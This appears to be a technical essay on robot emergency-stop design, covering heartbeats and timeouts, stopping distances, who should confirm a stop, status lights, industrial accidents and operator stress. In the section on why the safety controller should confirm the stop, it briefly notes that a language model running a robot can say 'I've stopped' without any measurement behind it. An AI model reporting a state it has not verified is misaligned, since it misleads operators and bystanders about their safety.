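Adding more acknowledgments cannot give both the station and the robot full confirmation, because the last message sent is always unconfirmed. If the station acknowledges the robot's acknowledgment, it has no confirmation that its own message arrived. The robot could confirm this with another reply, but that reply would then be unconfirmed.

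Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem. Two generals must attack together or not at all, but they can communicate only through messengers who may be captured. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) credits Jim Gray with formalizing the problem in 1978 and describes it as the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

The proof starts by assuming that some exchange of messages leads both generals to attack. The general who sent the last message cannot know whether it arrived, and so attacks either way. Since neither may attack alone, the other must also attack either way, which makes the last message unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message, so the generals would attack without communicating at all. This contradicts the condition that neither general will attack without hearing from the other.

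In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses trace the difficulty to the need for common knowledge. Both generals must know about the attack, know that the other knows, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end. *Common knowledge revisited* restates their result that if messengers are unreliable, neither general ever attacks under any correct plan.

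A stop is an easier problem because the robot can halt without knowing what the operator knows, and an unnecessary halt is usually harmless. If a reply based on measured speed reaches the operator, it shows whether the robot had stopped when it sent the reply, but no exchange of messages can guarantee that a reply will arrive in time.

### Stopping on silence

The usual solution is a heartbeat, a message the operator's station sends at a fixed interval. The robot stops if no heartbeat arrives within a set timeout. After the station stops sending them, the robot must halt within the timeout plus its braking time, even if no further messages get through in either direction. The operator can therefore rely on elapsed time instead of a reply.

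This conclusion holds only if the robot's timer and brakes work and the robot rejects heartbeats that are too old. Otherwise, a heartbeat delayed in a network buffer could arrive late and restart the timer. The station must also stop sending permission as soon as somebody presses stop, as Spot's does. Otherwise, if the stop command were lost, the station's heartbeats could keep the robot moving.

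A heartbeat shows only that whatever sends it is still running. MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog* explains that MAVSDK, a software library for controlling MAVLink drones, normally keeps sending heartbeats even when the application around it has frozen, so the drone cannot detect the freeze. An optional feature sends heartbeats only while the application keeps signaling that it is active. MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol* similarly advises against sending heartbeats from a part of the program that does not detect faults elsewhere. A stop station's heartbeat should depend on the code that reads the stop button.

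The robot's response to lost communication also matters. The bolting robot described in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) keeps following the last reference it received if communication fails. This keeps an arm stable if the reference is a fixed position, but a mobile robot that kept following its last speed command would keep driving.

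### The cost in needless stops

A robot that stops on silence will sometimes stop when nobody wants it to. If it halts after *k* heartbeats in a row go missing, and each goes missing independently with probability *q*, the average number of heartbeats until a needless stop is

(q⁻ᵏ − 1) / (1 − q).

If 10% of heartbeats are lost independently and the robot stops after three misses in a row, it will stop needlessly every 1,110 heartbeats on average, or about every two minutes at ten heartbeats per second.

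| Share of heartbeats lost | Interval | Timeout | Misses before a stop | Average time between needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 3 | 1.9 minutes |
| 10% | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 5 | 3.1 hours |
| 10% | 0.05 s | 0.3 s | 6 | 15 hours |
| 1% | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 3 | 28 hours |

Sending heartbeats twice as often helps more here than lengthening the timeout, and it does not increase the stopping distance. But real losses come in bursts. If a passing truck blocks the signal for half a second, a robot with a 0.3-second timeout will stop no matter how often the station sends heartbeats.

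Late messages cause the same trouble as lost ones. In *Incoming MAVLink data handling*, a developer on the PX4 forum traced repeated disconnections to a heartbeat that arrived a fraction of a second late. *Converging Safety and Security* (2026) compared wireless networks for factory safety functions and found that Wi-Fi 6 had a lower average delay than a private 5G network. It suggests that 5G may still be preferable because its worst delays are bounded, which leads to fewer unnecessary shutdowns.

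Factory networks can be much stricter than the examples in the table. According to *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018), safety protocols for hand-held panels typically send a message every 4 to 8 milliseconds and stop the machine after less than 30 milliseconds without one. Losing any safety message can then trigger an emergency stop.

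Needless stops are a safety problem because people who are tired of them may lengthen the timeout or disable it. A stop may also make a legged robot fall. Boston Dynamics' Keepalive Service allows a gradual response. In its example, Spot records an event after 10 seconds without a signal, starts to return after 15, cuts motor power after 25 and switches off after 60. This schedule may suit an inspection robot in an empty plant but would be far too slow near people.

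Designers can also help operators avoid losing the link. In *A New UGV Teleoperation Interface With Network Connectivity Awareness*, Parasuraman, Caccamo and colleagues (2017) put a coloured border around a ground robot's video feed. The border was green in directions where the signal was stronger and red where it was weaker. In a maze search task, people using the border found more objects and had fewer missions cut short by connection problems than people using ordinary signal bars.

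### How far the robot travels in the meantime

The distance a robot covers before it stops depends on its speed *v*, the delay *t* before braking starts and the braking time *b*. If it slows evenly, its average speed while braking is half its original speed, so the distance is

d = vt + vb/2.

For example, a delivery robot might move at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, start braking after 0.3 seconds without a heartbeat, and take 0.5 seconds to stop. If the link fails just after a heartbeat arrives, the robot travels 0.45 metres before it starts braking and 0.375 metres while braking, 0.825 metres in all.

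| Delay before braking starts | Total distance at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|
| None, because the stop command arrives at once | 0.375 m |
| 0.3-second timeout | 0.825 m |
| 0.5-second timeout, the longest that IEC 62745 recommends | 1.125 m |
| 5 seconds, or five missed heartbeats at one per second | 7.875 m |

The last row reflects common practice on drone radio links. According to MAVLink, components usually send one heartbeat per second and treat the other side as disconnected after four or five missed heartbeats. This delay may be acceptable for a drone high above a field, which has room to drift and should not switch off its motors anyway, but it is a poor default for a robot that uses pavements.

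Without a heartbeat, the robot keeps moving while the operator wonders whether the stop command arrived. It travels another 1.5 metres for every second the operator waits before trying another stop. If an app sends the command three times, waiting one second for a reply each time, the robot travels 4.5 metres before the app displays an error.

The station should therefore base its timeout for confirming a stop on the robot's actual stopping time. The delivery robot should have stopped 0.8 seconds after the press, plus a small allowance for message delays. If the station has no confirmation after one second, it should display "Stop not confirmed. Keep clear and use the button on the robot." Anyone who already has another stop device within reach should use it immediately, without waiting for the message.

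Wireless stops can be fast enough for this schedule. *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time* (2024) tested a wireless emergency stop connected through a private 5G network. More than 99% of stop signals took effect within 99 milliseconds, and the slowest took 113.5 milliseconds. The minimum safety distance was 0.3 metres, assuming a hand moves at up to 2 m/s. This distance leaves almost no time for braking, so a moving robot would need a larger one.

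### When people press again

People who see no response will press again, as the worker in Cupertino apparently did. Repeated stop commands should be harmless, but the replies to them can be confusing.

A MAVLink acknowledgment identifies the type of command but not which copy the drone is answering. A PX4 forum user asks in *What's the sense of confirmation field in COMMAND_LONG* how to tell which of several similar commands the ground station is retransmitting. One reply in *Question about handling command ACK ambiguity*, on the same problem, suggests sending one command of a given type at a time and waiting for its acknowledgment or a timeout. This makes sense for changing modes but not for stopping, because a second press of the stop button should always send the command immediately.

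A second press of the stop button can produce an error because the first one worked. Under MAVLink's rules, a drone still carrying out a long command should answer a repeat of it with "temporarily rejected". ROS 2's *action_msgs/srv/CancelGoal Service* returns an error code if the goal has already ended. An app that shows only the latest reply could display "Stop rejected" while the robot is braking normally.

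The station should number each press of the stop button, send it immediately and combine the replies into one status. If the robot accepts any press, the status should then show the robot's measured speed, even if a rejection arrives later.

Commands that start motion need stricter treatment, because an old one can arrive when it is no longer safe to move. In *MAVLink connection freezes with heartbeat timeout and tx_buffer_overruns*, a PX4 forum user describes a link that froze about 11 minutes into a flight and recovered after roughly a minute, with its command sequence badly out of sync. If a "Resume" command waited in a queue during such a freeze, it could reach the robot after somebody had pressed stop. The robot should therefore discard any movement command issued before its latest reset, though it can safely obey a late stop command.

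### Frozen screens and old data

A display can mislead an operator when its readings are accurate but old. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the printer that recorded them ran over an hour and a half behind events. At one point it jammed and lost information. The Predator console that locked up near Nogales also left the pilot looking at frozen data.

A speed of "0.0 m/s" on the operator's screen may be a current measurement, or it may be the last one received before the link failed, taken while the robot was waiting at a kerb. A "Connected" status may also be out of date. If a relay computer passes messages between the operator's station and the robot, the station can stay connected to the relay after the robot has stopped sending messages.

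Every measurement should carry the time at which the robot took it, and the screen should show its age, as in "0.0 m/s, 0.2 seconds ago". The time of arrival is not enough, since a message can spend several seconds in a queue. The station also has to allow for differences between its clock and the robot's, for example by exchanging timed messages. Once a reading is too old, the station should replace it with "Speed unknown". Greying out the number is less safe because people may still read it.

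The measurement used to confirm a stop must also be taken after the command, because a zero speed recorded just before the command doesn't show whether the robot carried it out.

None of this helps if the screen has frozen, because a frozen program can't update the age or display a warning. A small symbol that moves only when new data arrives would let the operator notice the freeze, although a frightened person may not check whether it has stopped. The light that marks a live stop button is more reliable if it runs on a circuit separate from the screen.

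In Spot's source code, the stop program reports OK after a successful check-in and ERROR after a timeout or connection failure, but it only logs certain other errors, including a wrong answer to the robot's challenge. An interface that displayed the last reported status could therefore continue to show OK after a failed check-in. The next check-in would usually correct this, but it would be better for the OK to expire automatically.

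### Why the safety controller should confirm the stop

The software that drives a robot is a poor source for confirming that the robot has stopped. When a learned policy outputs zero speed, it has only issued a command, which the motors may not have followed. Its report is even less reliable if the policy caused the dangerous movement or its computer has crashed. If the robot talks through a language model, the model can also generate "I've stopped" without any measurement to support it.

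The safety controller should produce the message that the robot has stopped and will stay stopped, because it carries out the stop, monitors its own faults and can read both the speed sensors and the circuit that powers the motors. Other software can pass this message to the operator's screen but should not be able to create or change it. The message needs to include the number of the stop command, the time of the measurement and a code that lets the operator's station verify where the message came from.

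*Converging Safety and Security* found that cryptographic protection added negligible computing time but made messages longer. On one type of wireless factory network, the longer messages cut the number of devices that could share a channel from eight to four, and to two at the fastest message rate.

The safety controller can also be wrong. If it measures only wheel rotation, it will report standstill while a robot with locked wheels slides down a wet ramp. A second kind of sensor, such as one that measures the movement of the robot's body, would detect the slide.

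The driving software has information that the safety controller lacks, such as which task the robot was doing and what it is set to do after a reset. The screen can show this below the confirmed state, clearly marked as coming from the driving software. People beside the robot may have no screen, so the safety controller should also directly control a light on the robot's body that shows when the stop is in force.

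## Showing whether a motionless robot is stopped, paused or waiting

If someone has locked off an arm's power supply, the arm will stay where it is. An arm waiting for its next part can look the same, but it may swing at full speed when a sensor detects the part.

| Why the robot is still | What can start it again | May a person approach? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has switched off the power and locked the switch | Whoever holds the key, by removing the lock and restoring power | Yes, after securing anything that could fall or spring back |
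| Emergency stop | A reset, then a start command | Yes, to help someone or look at a problem, but not to work inside the machine, because another person could reset it |
| Protective stop | A reset or, on some robots, the end of the condition that caused it | Only if it needs a manual reset and nobody else can give one |
| Paused | A resume command, possibly from a remote control station | No |
| Waiting for a part or signal | A sensor, a timer or another machine | No |
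| Thinking | The end of a calculation | No |

The last column applies to robots that people normally have to keep away from. People may approach a robot in any of these states if its speed and force limits make contact harmless and it isn't holding anything sharp or hot.

A waiting robot is particularly dangerous because a person who approaches it may trigger the signal it needs to start moving, for example by nudging a part into place. A newer problem is that some robots stand still for several seconds while their software plans the next movement, with no outward sign of when it will finish.

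### One manufacturer's safety states

Universal Robots makes arms that often work near people. Its *Dashboard Server Remote Control Interface e-Series* lists 11 safety states that other software can read from the arm. People nearby see a ring of light at the arm's base, and the company's *Light Ring* lists the colours. The company's *Safety I/O* explains how the main kinds of stop differ.

| Reported state | Light ring | Motor power | What ends the stop |
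|---|---|---|---|
| NORMAL | Steady green while a program runs in automatic mode | On | Not a stop |
| REDUCED (lower limits on speed and force) | Slowly flashing green | On | Not a stop |
| PROTECTIVE_STOP | Steady yellow | On | An unlock command |
| SAFEGUARD_STOP and two more specific versions of it | Steady yellow | On | A manual reset, or an automatic one when the safeguard clears |
| ROBOT_EMERGENCY_STOP, SYSTEM_EMERGENCY_STOP | Steady red | Off | A manual reset, then releasing the brakes |
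| VIOLATION, FAULT | Dark | Off | Restarting the safety system, which leaves the arm unpowered |

The arm triggers a protective stop itself, while a safeguard stop comes from an outside device such as a door switch. The remaining state, RECOVERY, also turns the ring yellow.

Yellow therefore covers some stops that last until a person acts and others that may end by themselves. The ring doesn't show which kind of stop it is, and someone deciding whether to reach into the machine needs to know. Red and yellow also come on while the arm is still slowing down, so neither colour proves that the arm has halted.

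The arm has no separate safety state for waiting. While it waits for a part, it will normally report its safety state as NORMAL, its mode as RUNNING and its program state as PLAYING, and the ring will be steady green. A moving arm gives the same reports and shows the same colour. According to ROS's *Robot state helper*, RUNNING means the arm has power, its brakes are off and it is ready to run.

The company installing the arm could add a better signal. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* includes a pair of outputs that change when the arm starts or stops moving. If the program is playing and the arm is still, a sign could light up reading "May start without warning". But the program's state comes from ordinary software, which can be wrong, so this combination should only add a warning and never switch on a light that invites people to approach.

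Workers who move between brands can also misread a status light, because the same signal can mean different things. Steady green means a program is running on a Universal Robots arm, but Doosan Robotics' *Status and Flange LED Color for Each Mode* uses it for an arm on standby in an area shared with people, where flashing green means the program is running. The *i4L Robots with EtherCAT User's Manual* warns that the robot's status light does not show whether the motors have power, so people have to check the front panel or an indicator they add themselves.

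### Accidents with robots that were still

On June 18, 2016, a sensor fault stopped a machine in a robot cell, a fenced area containing several robots, at the Ajin USA car-parts plant in Cusseta, Alabama. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *Decision and Order* describes what followed, based partly on security camera footage. Several employees, including two supervisors, went into the cell to fix the machine. They had been inside for more than a minute when a 20-year-old operator joined them. A robot arm then suddenly energized and crushed her against other equipment, and she died the next day.

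The plant had a lockout procedure to prevent this. Opening the gate at the back of the cell deactivated its robots, and everyone who entered was supposed to hang a personal lock on the gate so that nobody could close it. No one had hung a lock that day. In the 15 minutes before the accident, operators had entered cells without locks five other times, each time with a supervisor present. Ajin admitted that the machinery could not have energized with proper lockout.

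The main failures were in isolating the power and in management, since managers had known about the missing locks since at least 2014. A better display would have been a poor substitute for a lock. But the case also shows how a motionless robot can mislead people, because the cell would have seemed safe after colleagues had spent a minute inside unharmed. On this line, sensors signaled the robots to move parts, and workers cleared a faulty sensor by wiping off the dust. Cleaning a sensor can trigger the signal a waiting robot needs to move. It is uncertain whether that happened here, because the commission says only that the robot suddenly energized.

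Troubleshooting of this kind is common in records of robot deaths. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths, at least 24 of them during maintenance. The records described the type of maintenance in 17 cases, and in 12 of those the worker was unjamming the robot, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Robots are often still during these tasks because something has gone wrong. Layne did not count how many of the robots were still when the worker approached, so the 12 deaths are only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

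Layne also summarizes investigations of individual deaths. One worker was clearing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated. Another was on top of a robot looking for tools when the injection moulding machine began its next cycle automatically. In a third case, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck the worker. It is unknown what these workers had seen or assumed, but a forklift, moulding machine or platform can look switched off between movements.

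Non-fatal accidents follow a similar pattern. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, analysed 369 accidents that injured robot operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43%, installation or preparation for 11%, and operation for 46%. The accidents during operation happened mostly in abnormal tasks, such as removing foreign material without properly stopping the robot. The robot sometimes started suddenly while the operator was dealing with an emergency.

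### Separating display from guarding and isolation

*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts two early deaths in which guarding failed. In Japan in 1981, Kenji Urada climbed over the fence around a robot he was trying to repair instead of unhooking it, which would have cut the robot's power. His colleagues could not help him at first because they did not know that opening the fence would stop the robot. In 1984, an American operator crossed a safety rail, bypassing its interlocked entrance, and the back end of the robot crushed him. Lights might have warned both men, but a barrier that people can easily climb over needs a sensor inside it to detect them.

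None of these accounts attributes a death to a display. This may partly reflect how people classify accidents. Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 Korean accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, including access to dangerous places. A worker who walked up to a waiting robot because it looked switched off would probably fall into that category, and the misleading light would not appear in the statistics. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), which examined 77 severe accidents in the United States, calls for more structured and detailed accident reports. Such reports could usefully include what the robot's lights and screens showed when the person approached.

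Some official advice has been too quick to treat a motionless robot as safe. The CDC, the US public health agency, tells supervisors to keep people out of a robot's operating area until someone has put the robot on "hold", powered it down or reduced its speed. A hold may leave the motors powered, so it protects people only if nothing else can release it. Washington State's fatality investigators are stricter, advising people not to enter the risk zone until the machine is in an emergency stop or has no power (Claims Journal, 2019). Even an emergency stop doesn't protect people enough for work inside a machine without a lock.

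### Energy that remains after a stop

Locking off a robot's electricity does not remove all its stored energy. A raised arm can fall, and compressed air or a spring can move a gripper. Brakes normally hold an unpowered arm in place, but releasing them to free a trapped person removes that support. Doosan Robotics warns that a joint will fall if someone leaves its brake released.

A stronger stop can make a robot more likely to drop its load. On a Universal Robots arm, an emergency stop cuts power to both the motors and the tool's electrical connections, while a safeguard stop leaves the tool unaffected. A gripper that needs this power to hold on will therefore keep its load in a safeguard stop, when the ring is yellow, but may drop it in an emergency stop, when the ring is red. The display should warn about the load separately, for example "Motors off. Gripper may release." A gripper closed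 by a spring can hold its load without power, but a person whose hand is caught in it will need another way to open it.

A robot may also move briefly after a protective stop. When a Universal Robots arm exceeds its force limit, it stops and then backs off to its earlier position. This relieves pressure on a person it has hit, but people should not count on it, because the ordinary controller performs the movement and it is not part of the safety function.

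### A safe stopped state for legged robots

The stop that makes a bolted-down arm safe can make a legged robot fall, as it does AgiBot's 35-kilogram X2. If the X2's centre of mass drops by half a metre, it releases

E = mgh = 35 × 9.8 × 0.5 ≈ 170 joules,

which is about the energy of a 17-kilogram sack falling one metre. It can also topple sideways and, at about 1.3 metres tall, could reach beyond the one-metre clearance that AgiBot asks for during performances.

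A legged robot is safely stopped when it rests on the ground in a posture from which it cannot fall further, its motors have no power, and a reset is needed to restore power. A robot standing still under power is only paused. The best emergency stop for most legged robots is therefore probably a category 1 stop in which the robot quickly lowers itself and then cuts power, like the settling option on Boston Dynamics' Spot. The safety controller should cut power after a short time limit even if the robot has not finished lowering itself. If the legs are causing the danger, for example by kicking someone, cutting power immediately may be safer even though the robot will fall.

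The signal needs to separate three conditions:

- **Standing under power.** "May move or fall. Keep clear."
- **Going down.** A flashing light and a sound, because people nearby have perhaps a second to step back.
- **Down and unpowered.** A steady light and the words "Motors off", which come on only after the safety controller has measured both the posture and the loss of motor power.

The light needs its own power supply so that cutting the motors doesn't turn it off. It should be visible from several sides, because a fallen robot may be lying on one of them. If the robot goes down but the controller can't confirm that the motors are off, the warning to keep clear should stay on.

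These proposed signals need testing. Lying down is already a fairly strong cue that a robot has stopped, but a robot that fell because of a software fault may try to get up again.

### Whether people understand lights on robots

Fernandez and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin found that even a familiar-looking light can be misread by people who haven't seen it used. They fitted a robot with yellow lights that blinked like a car's turn signal when the robot was about to change lanes in a corridor. In a pilot study with 13 people, some thought the light indicated the robot's path, while others took it as an instruction about which way to go themselves.

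*Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability* (Fernandez, John and colleagues, 2018) describes a main experiment with usable data from 40 participants, ten in each of four groups. Each person walked down a corridor 1.85 metres wide towards an approaching robot. Half of them first saw the robot change lanes at the far end, without anyone explaining why. The researchers counted a conflict when the person and the robot blocked each other or the person had to swerve at the last moment.

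| | No earlier lane change | One earlier lane change |
|---|---|---|
| No light | 10 of 10 had a conflict | 7 of 10 |
| Blinking light | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The light alone made no significant difference, but it worked well after a single demonstration. The experiment made conflicts very likely because the robot always moved to the side people preferred and turned at the last moment, so the rates would be lower in an ordinary corridor. The groups were small and the participants came from one university, but the gap between conflict rates of 9 in 10 and 2 in 10 is large enough to take seriously.

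This suggests that designers could easily teach people what a stop light means by having it turn on every time the robot stops in front of them. That would not help someone who first encounters the robot when it is already still. A more natural signal may need less teaching. A follow-up, *Unclogging Our Arteries* (2019), found that people understood the gaze of a virtual head on the robot more clearly than the turn signal. Gaze can show where a robot is about to go, but it seems poorly suited to showing whether the robot's motors have power.

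Other experiments are more favourable to lights. *Enhancing human understanding of a mobile robot's state and actions* (Baraka, Rosenthal and Veloso, 2016) describes an online study of lights on CoBot, a mobile service robot, and *Mobile Service Robot State Revealing through Expressive Lights* (Baraka and Veloso, 2018) develops the idea further. When an obstacle blocked the robot, people who saw a rapidly pulsing red light were significantly better at choosing the reason for its behaviour than those who saw no light. But participants chose from a list of answers, which a person meeting the robot in a corridor wouldn't have. Fernandez and colleagues also criticize the work for using videos instead of encounters with a real robot.

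A review by Riener, Patel and colleagues (2025), *Human-Robot Communication*, found only 10 suitable studies among 3,388 search results. The studies used red, often blinking or pulsing, to show that a robot was blocked, had an error or was not open to interaction. These meanings call for different behaviour from someone near a motionless robot. A blocked robot may drive off as soon as the person steps aside, while a robot with an error may stay put until someone repairs it. No study in the review tested such overlapping signals together.

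In an experiment by Song and Yamada, participants variously interpreted a robot's rapidly blinking red light as meaning that it had an error, was warning someone or was patrolling. In another experiment, by Muthugala and colleagues, more than 86% of participants agreed that red meant blocked and green meant normal operation, but agreement with a suggested meaning is weaker evidence that a signal is clear than a correct guess. *The Power of Color* (2018) has a similar limitation because its 56 participants watched videos and chose the colour that best fitted each robot state.

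Some people also have difficulty distinguishing red from green. Riener and colleagues cite estimates of about 8% among white men and up to 6.5% among Chinese and Japanese men. A stop signal should therefore differ from other signals in position, pattern or wording as well as colour.

Some researchers are testing more expressive signals. In *Learning to Communicate Functional States with Nonverbal Expressions for Improved Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), 24 participants judged whether a robot was stuck, finished or making progress, before and after an algorithm used their responses to adapt the robot's signals. Such adaptation could suit a robot with regular co-workers, but a passer-by needs a signal that works for everyone. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) surveyed 55 people to test whether a robot's movements can convey confidence, curiosity, hesitance or fear. A hesitant movement might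 show that a robot is processing, but a robot under an emergency stop can't signal by moving.

The evidence supports using only a few light signals. Bystanders most need to know whether a robot may move or will stay still until somebody resets it. The safety controller should turn on the "will stay still" signal only when it has confirmed that state. Every other condition, including a dark or broken light, should count as "may move".

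### Displaying the cause, the reset and the restart

A stop that resets automatically is dangerous when a person can walk past the sensor that triggered it. For example, a robot may stop when someone walks through a light curtain, a row of beams across the entrance to its work area. Once the person is inside, the beams clear, and automatic reset can let the robot start again next to them. Universal Robots' *PolyScope X* says standards forbid automatic reset when the safeguard does not detect a person exposed to the hazard. For a door, Universal Robots allows it only where the operator cannot go through and close the door behind them. Otherwise the reset button belongs outside, where people inside can't reach it.

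Touching an arm to check that it has stopped can restart it. Doosan Robotics' "Nudge" function lets a person resume work after a protective stop by pushing the arm, if the tool is within a designated collaborative zone. This is convenient for someone who works with the arm all day but could startle a visitor. When the function is on, the arm should have a sign that reads "Push to resume".

ISO's rule that a reset must not start the machine works best when the screen shows the steps separately. Universal Robots' *Stop recovery* has one command to close the message about a protective stop and another to unlock the stop, and playing the program takes a third. If someone tries to unlock the stop within five seconds, the arm can refuse and return a message to inspect the cause first. Universal Robots' entry for the unlock command applies this wait to every protective stop, but another passage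 in its documentation limits it to cases where one joint has had 50 stops of one type within eight hours. The delay discourages reflexive unlocking but doesn't ensure that anyone looks at the robot.

Software can merge these steps again. The ROS helper program can power on a Universal Robots arm, release its brakes and start its program in response to one request. This is useful in a laboratory, but a person beside the arm would see it go from unpowered to moving without a separate reset. A station that offers this command should label it "Power on and start program" and have the arm sound a warning before it moves.

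Inconvenient resets also create pressure to merge steps. In *Does anyone know how to resolve the issue*, a user of ABB robots complains that resetting the safety signals now also switches on the motors, and that operators have to walk around a line tens of metres long to press the physical reset button. The walk makes the reset somewhat safer if it takes the operator past places where a colleague could be hidden. A remote reset would need another reliable way to check those places.

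Legged robots need a separate step for standing up between reset and restart. A reset that also moves the joints, like the X2's, could injure someone trying to lift the robot off a colleague. The RBQ is safer in this respect because it has a separate command for standing up. The screen should offer "Stand up" only after the reset, and "Resume task" only once the robot is standing.

The panel should show the cause of a stop for as long as the stop lasts. The OPC Foundation's *SafetyStateType ObjectType Definition*, part of a standard format for exchanging data between machines, provides for lists of a robot's emergency and protective stop functions, each with its name and current state. A panel can use these lists to show which button someone pressed or which gate is open. If several stops are active, the panel should list them all, because an operator who clears the only one displayed may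 conclude that the reset is broken and look for a way around it.

A useful message would give the cause, the remaining steps and what the robot will do when it restarts: "Stopped: Gate 2 open. Motors on. Check that nobody is inside, close the gate and press Reset outside it. The robot will then wait for Start. Its first movement will be towards the conveyor." After the reset, the message should change to "Ready to start. Keep clear", because the robot is still motionless but will move at the next command.

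## Designing status displays for operators under stress

An operator who has to stop a robot may have only a second or two to do it, and may then doubt whether they did it properly. A panel that explains why the robot stopped and how to restart it suits someone who has time to read.

*Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes such a moment in workshops where professional dancers improvised with robot arms. Someone mistakenly played a movement on one arm that the team had recorded on the other, which had different surroundings. A dancer was leaning back on cushions beside the arm. For about ten seconds, people exchanged glances, shifted position and made worried noises, but nobody spoke. When the arm came close to the dancer's thigh, the team member in charge of the emergency stop pressed it, and the arm froze with a loud clunk. She later recalled thinking, "my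 God, I haven't pressed it properly". The clunk presumably ended her doubt, but an operator too far away to hear it would have had to rely on a display.

### What stress does to memory and choice

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields et al., 2016) combined 51 experiments with 2,486 participants. The stressors included speaking in front of judges, holding a hand in ice water and, in a few harsher cases, a mock prisoner-of-war experience. Effects are in standard deviations, and a minus sign means stress made performance worse. The last column below adds robot examples, which the experiments did not test.

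| Ability | Average effect of stress | When a robot operator might need it |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, or holding information in mind | −0.20 | Keeping track of which stops are still active |
| Cognitive flexibility, or switching between approaches | −0.30 | Giving up on an app and looking for a physical button |
| Ignoring distractions | −0.21 | Picking out one warning among several |
| Holding back a response | +0.30 | Not pressing "Resume" out of habit |

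These effects are small. If scores follow a normal curve, an effect of −0.30 means a randomly chosen stressed person does worse than a randomly chosen unstressed one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if stress had no effect.

The effect on working memory depended on how much the task required people to remember. It was −0.30 when they had to hold a lot in mind, and otherwise −0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Stress should therefore do little to impair an operator's use of an interface that requires little remembering.

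The estimates in the other rows are less certain. The one for cognitive flexibility comes from only six studies with 280 participants, and a later experiment, *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching*, suggests the opposite effect. Dang (2017) argues in a commentary that the analysis misclassified some of the tasks behind the last two rows.

All these figures come from tasks such as remembering a sequence of items, not from stopping a dangerous machine. More severe stressors impaired working memory more, so a real emergency could have a larger effect. The impairment also grew with the time between the start of the stress and the test, although this pattern weakened once the analysis accounted for how well each study controlled other influences. If the pattern holds, stress may impair operators more while they work out how to reset and restart a robot than in the second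 before they press stop.

### Missed sounds and narrowed attention

People who are concentrating can fail to hear an audible alarm, an effect psychologists call inattentional deafness. In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, 28 pilots each made two landings in a flight simulator, with an alarm sounding during each. All of them noticed it in the ordinary landing. When they also had to deal with windshear, a sudden change in the wind, 11 did not report the alarm or react to it appropriately.

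Raveh and Lavie (2014), in *Load-induced inattentional deafness*, found in four experiments that a harder visual search made people worse at detecting a tone. This happened even when the tone sounded in half the trials and participants reported it before answering the visual question, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The effect seems weaker when both tasks use hearing. *The unnoticed zoo* describes an earlier experiment in which 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone during an easy task and only 7 did during a hard one. It also describes four later experiments that used sounds for both tasks and found no such effect. An operator watching a robot thrash about near a colleague is doing a mainly visual task, and so is probably at risk of missing an audible alert.

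Visual attention can narrow too. Aviation researchers use the term attentional tunnelling for a pilot's fixation on one display or problem at the expense of others. The captain of the John S. McCain may have experienced this, as he recalled staring at the rudder indicator while his ship kept turning.

Stress can also make people more distractible. In *Acute stress is associated with increased auditory distraction*, odd sounds disrupted a visual task more for stressed participants than for others, particularly early in the session. An operator may therefore miss an important alarm when overloaded and be distracted by an unimportant one at another time. Both are reasons to use few sounds.

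### How quickly people stop a robot

Several experiments from the 1980s and 1990s measured how long people take to stop a robot arm that moves unexpectedly. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, asked nine men to hit a button whenever an arm went past its expected stopping point, which happened three times in every 20 to 30 movements. At 15 centimetres per second, the men took about 0.40 seconds to react and the arm overran by 6 centimetres. At 45 centimetres per second, they took about 0.25 seconds and it overran by 10.9 centimetres. The distance less than doubled when the speed tripled because people noticed faster overruns sooner.

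Helander and colleagues divide the total time into three parts:

T = T(notice) + T(decide) + T(move the hand).

The middle part, the decision, can fail without affecting the average reaction time, because someone who decides that nothing is wrong never presses the button. The model predicts more of these misses in workplaces that make stopping the line costly. Social pressure can have a similar effect. During another dance, the arm briefly touched a dancer's back, and the person responsible for the stop button looked distressed but did not press it, partly because the dancer seemed to be taking the risk on purpose. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast with Human Decision Cost* (Etherton and Sneckenberger, 1990) measured how often its nine participants failed to respond as well as how far the arm overran.

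People take longer to react when a robot's movement surprises them. Helander and colleagues also describe a Japanese experiment by Sugimoto, in which people pressed a button to raise the arm and it came towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press stop, but two standard deviations above the average was 1.42 seconds. In that time, an arm moving at 14 centimetres per second travels almost 20 centimetres, and a programmer's face may be only 20 to 30 centimetres away. At 25 centimetres per second, the limit in American and international standards at the time, the arm would travel 35.5 centimetres. In 2021, 25 centimetres per second was still the general limit for teaching collaborative robots.

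*Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged* (Fukaya, 1993) compared ways of noticing that a robot had started. In preliminary tests with a small robot arm, people who were touching it responded fastest, and people who could only listen for its motor missed 30% of the starts, even in a room as quiet as an office. A separate test measured how much longer people took to respond when their hand was not already on the button.

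| Situation | Average time to press |
|---|---|
| Waiting for an overrun at 45 cm/s (Helander and colleagues) | 0.25 s |
| Waiting for an overrun at 15 cm/s (Helander and colleagues) | 0.40 s |
| Arm moves towards the person instead of rising (Sugimoto) | 0.53 s |
| Touching an arm that starts suddenly (Fukaya) | 0.49 s |
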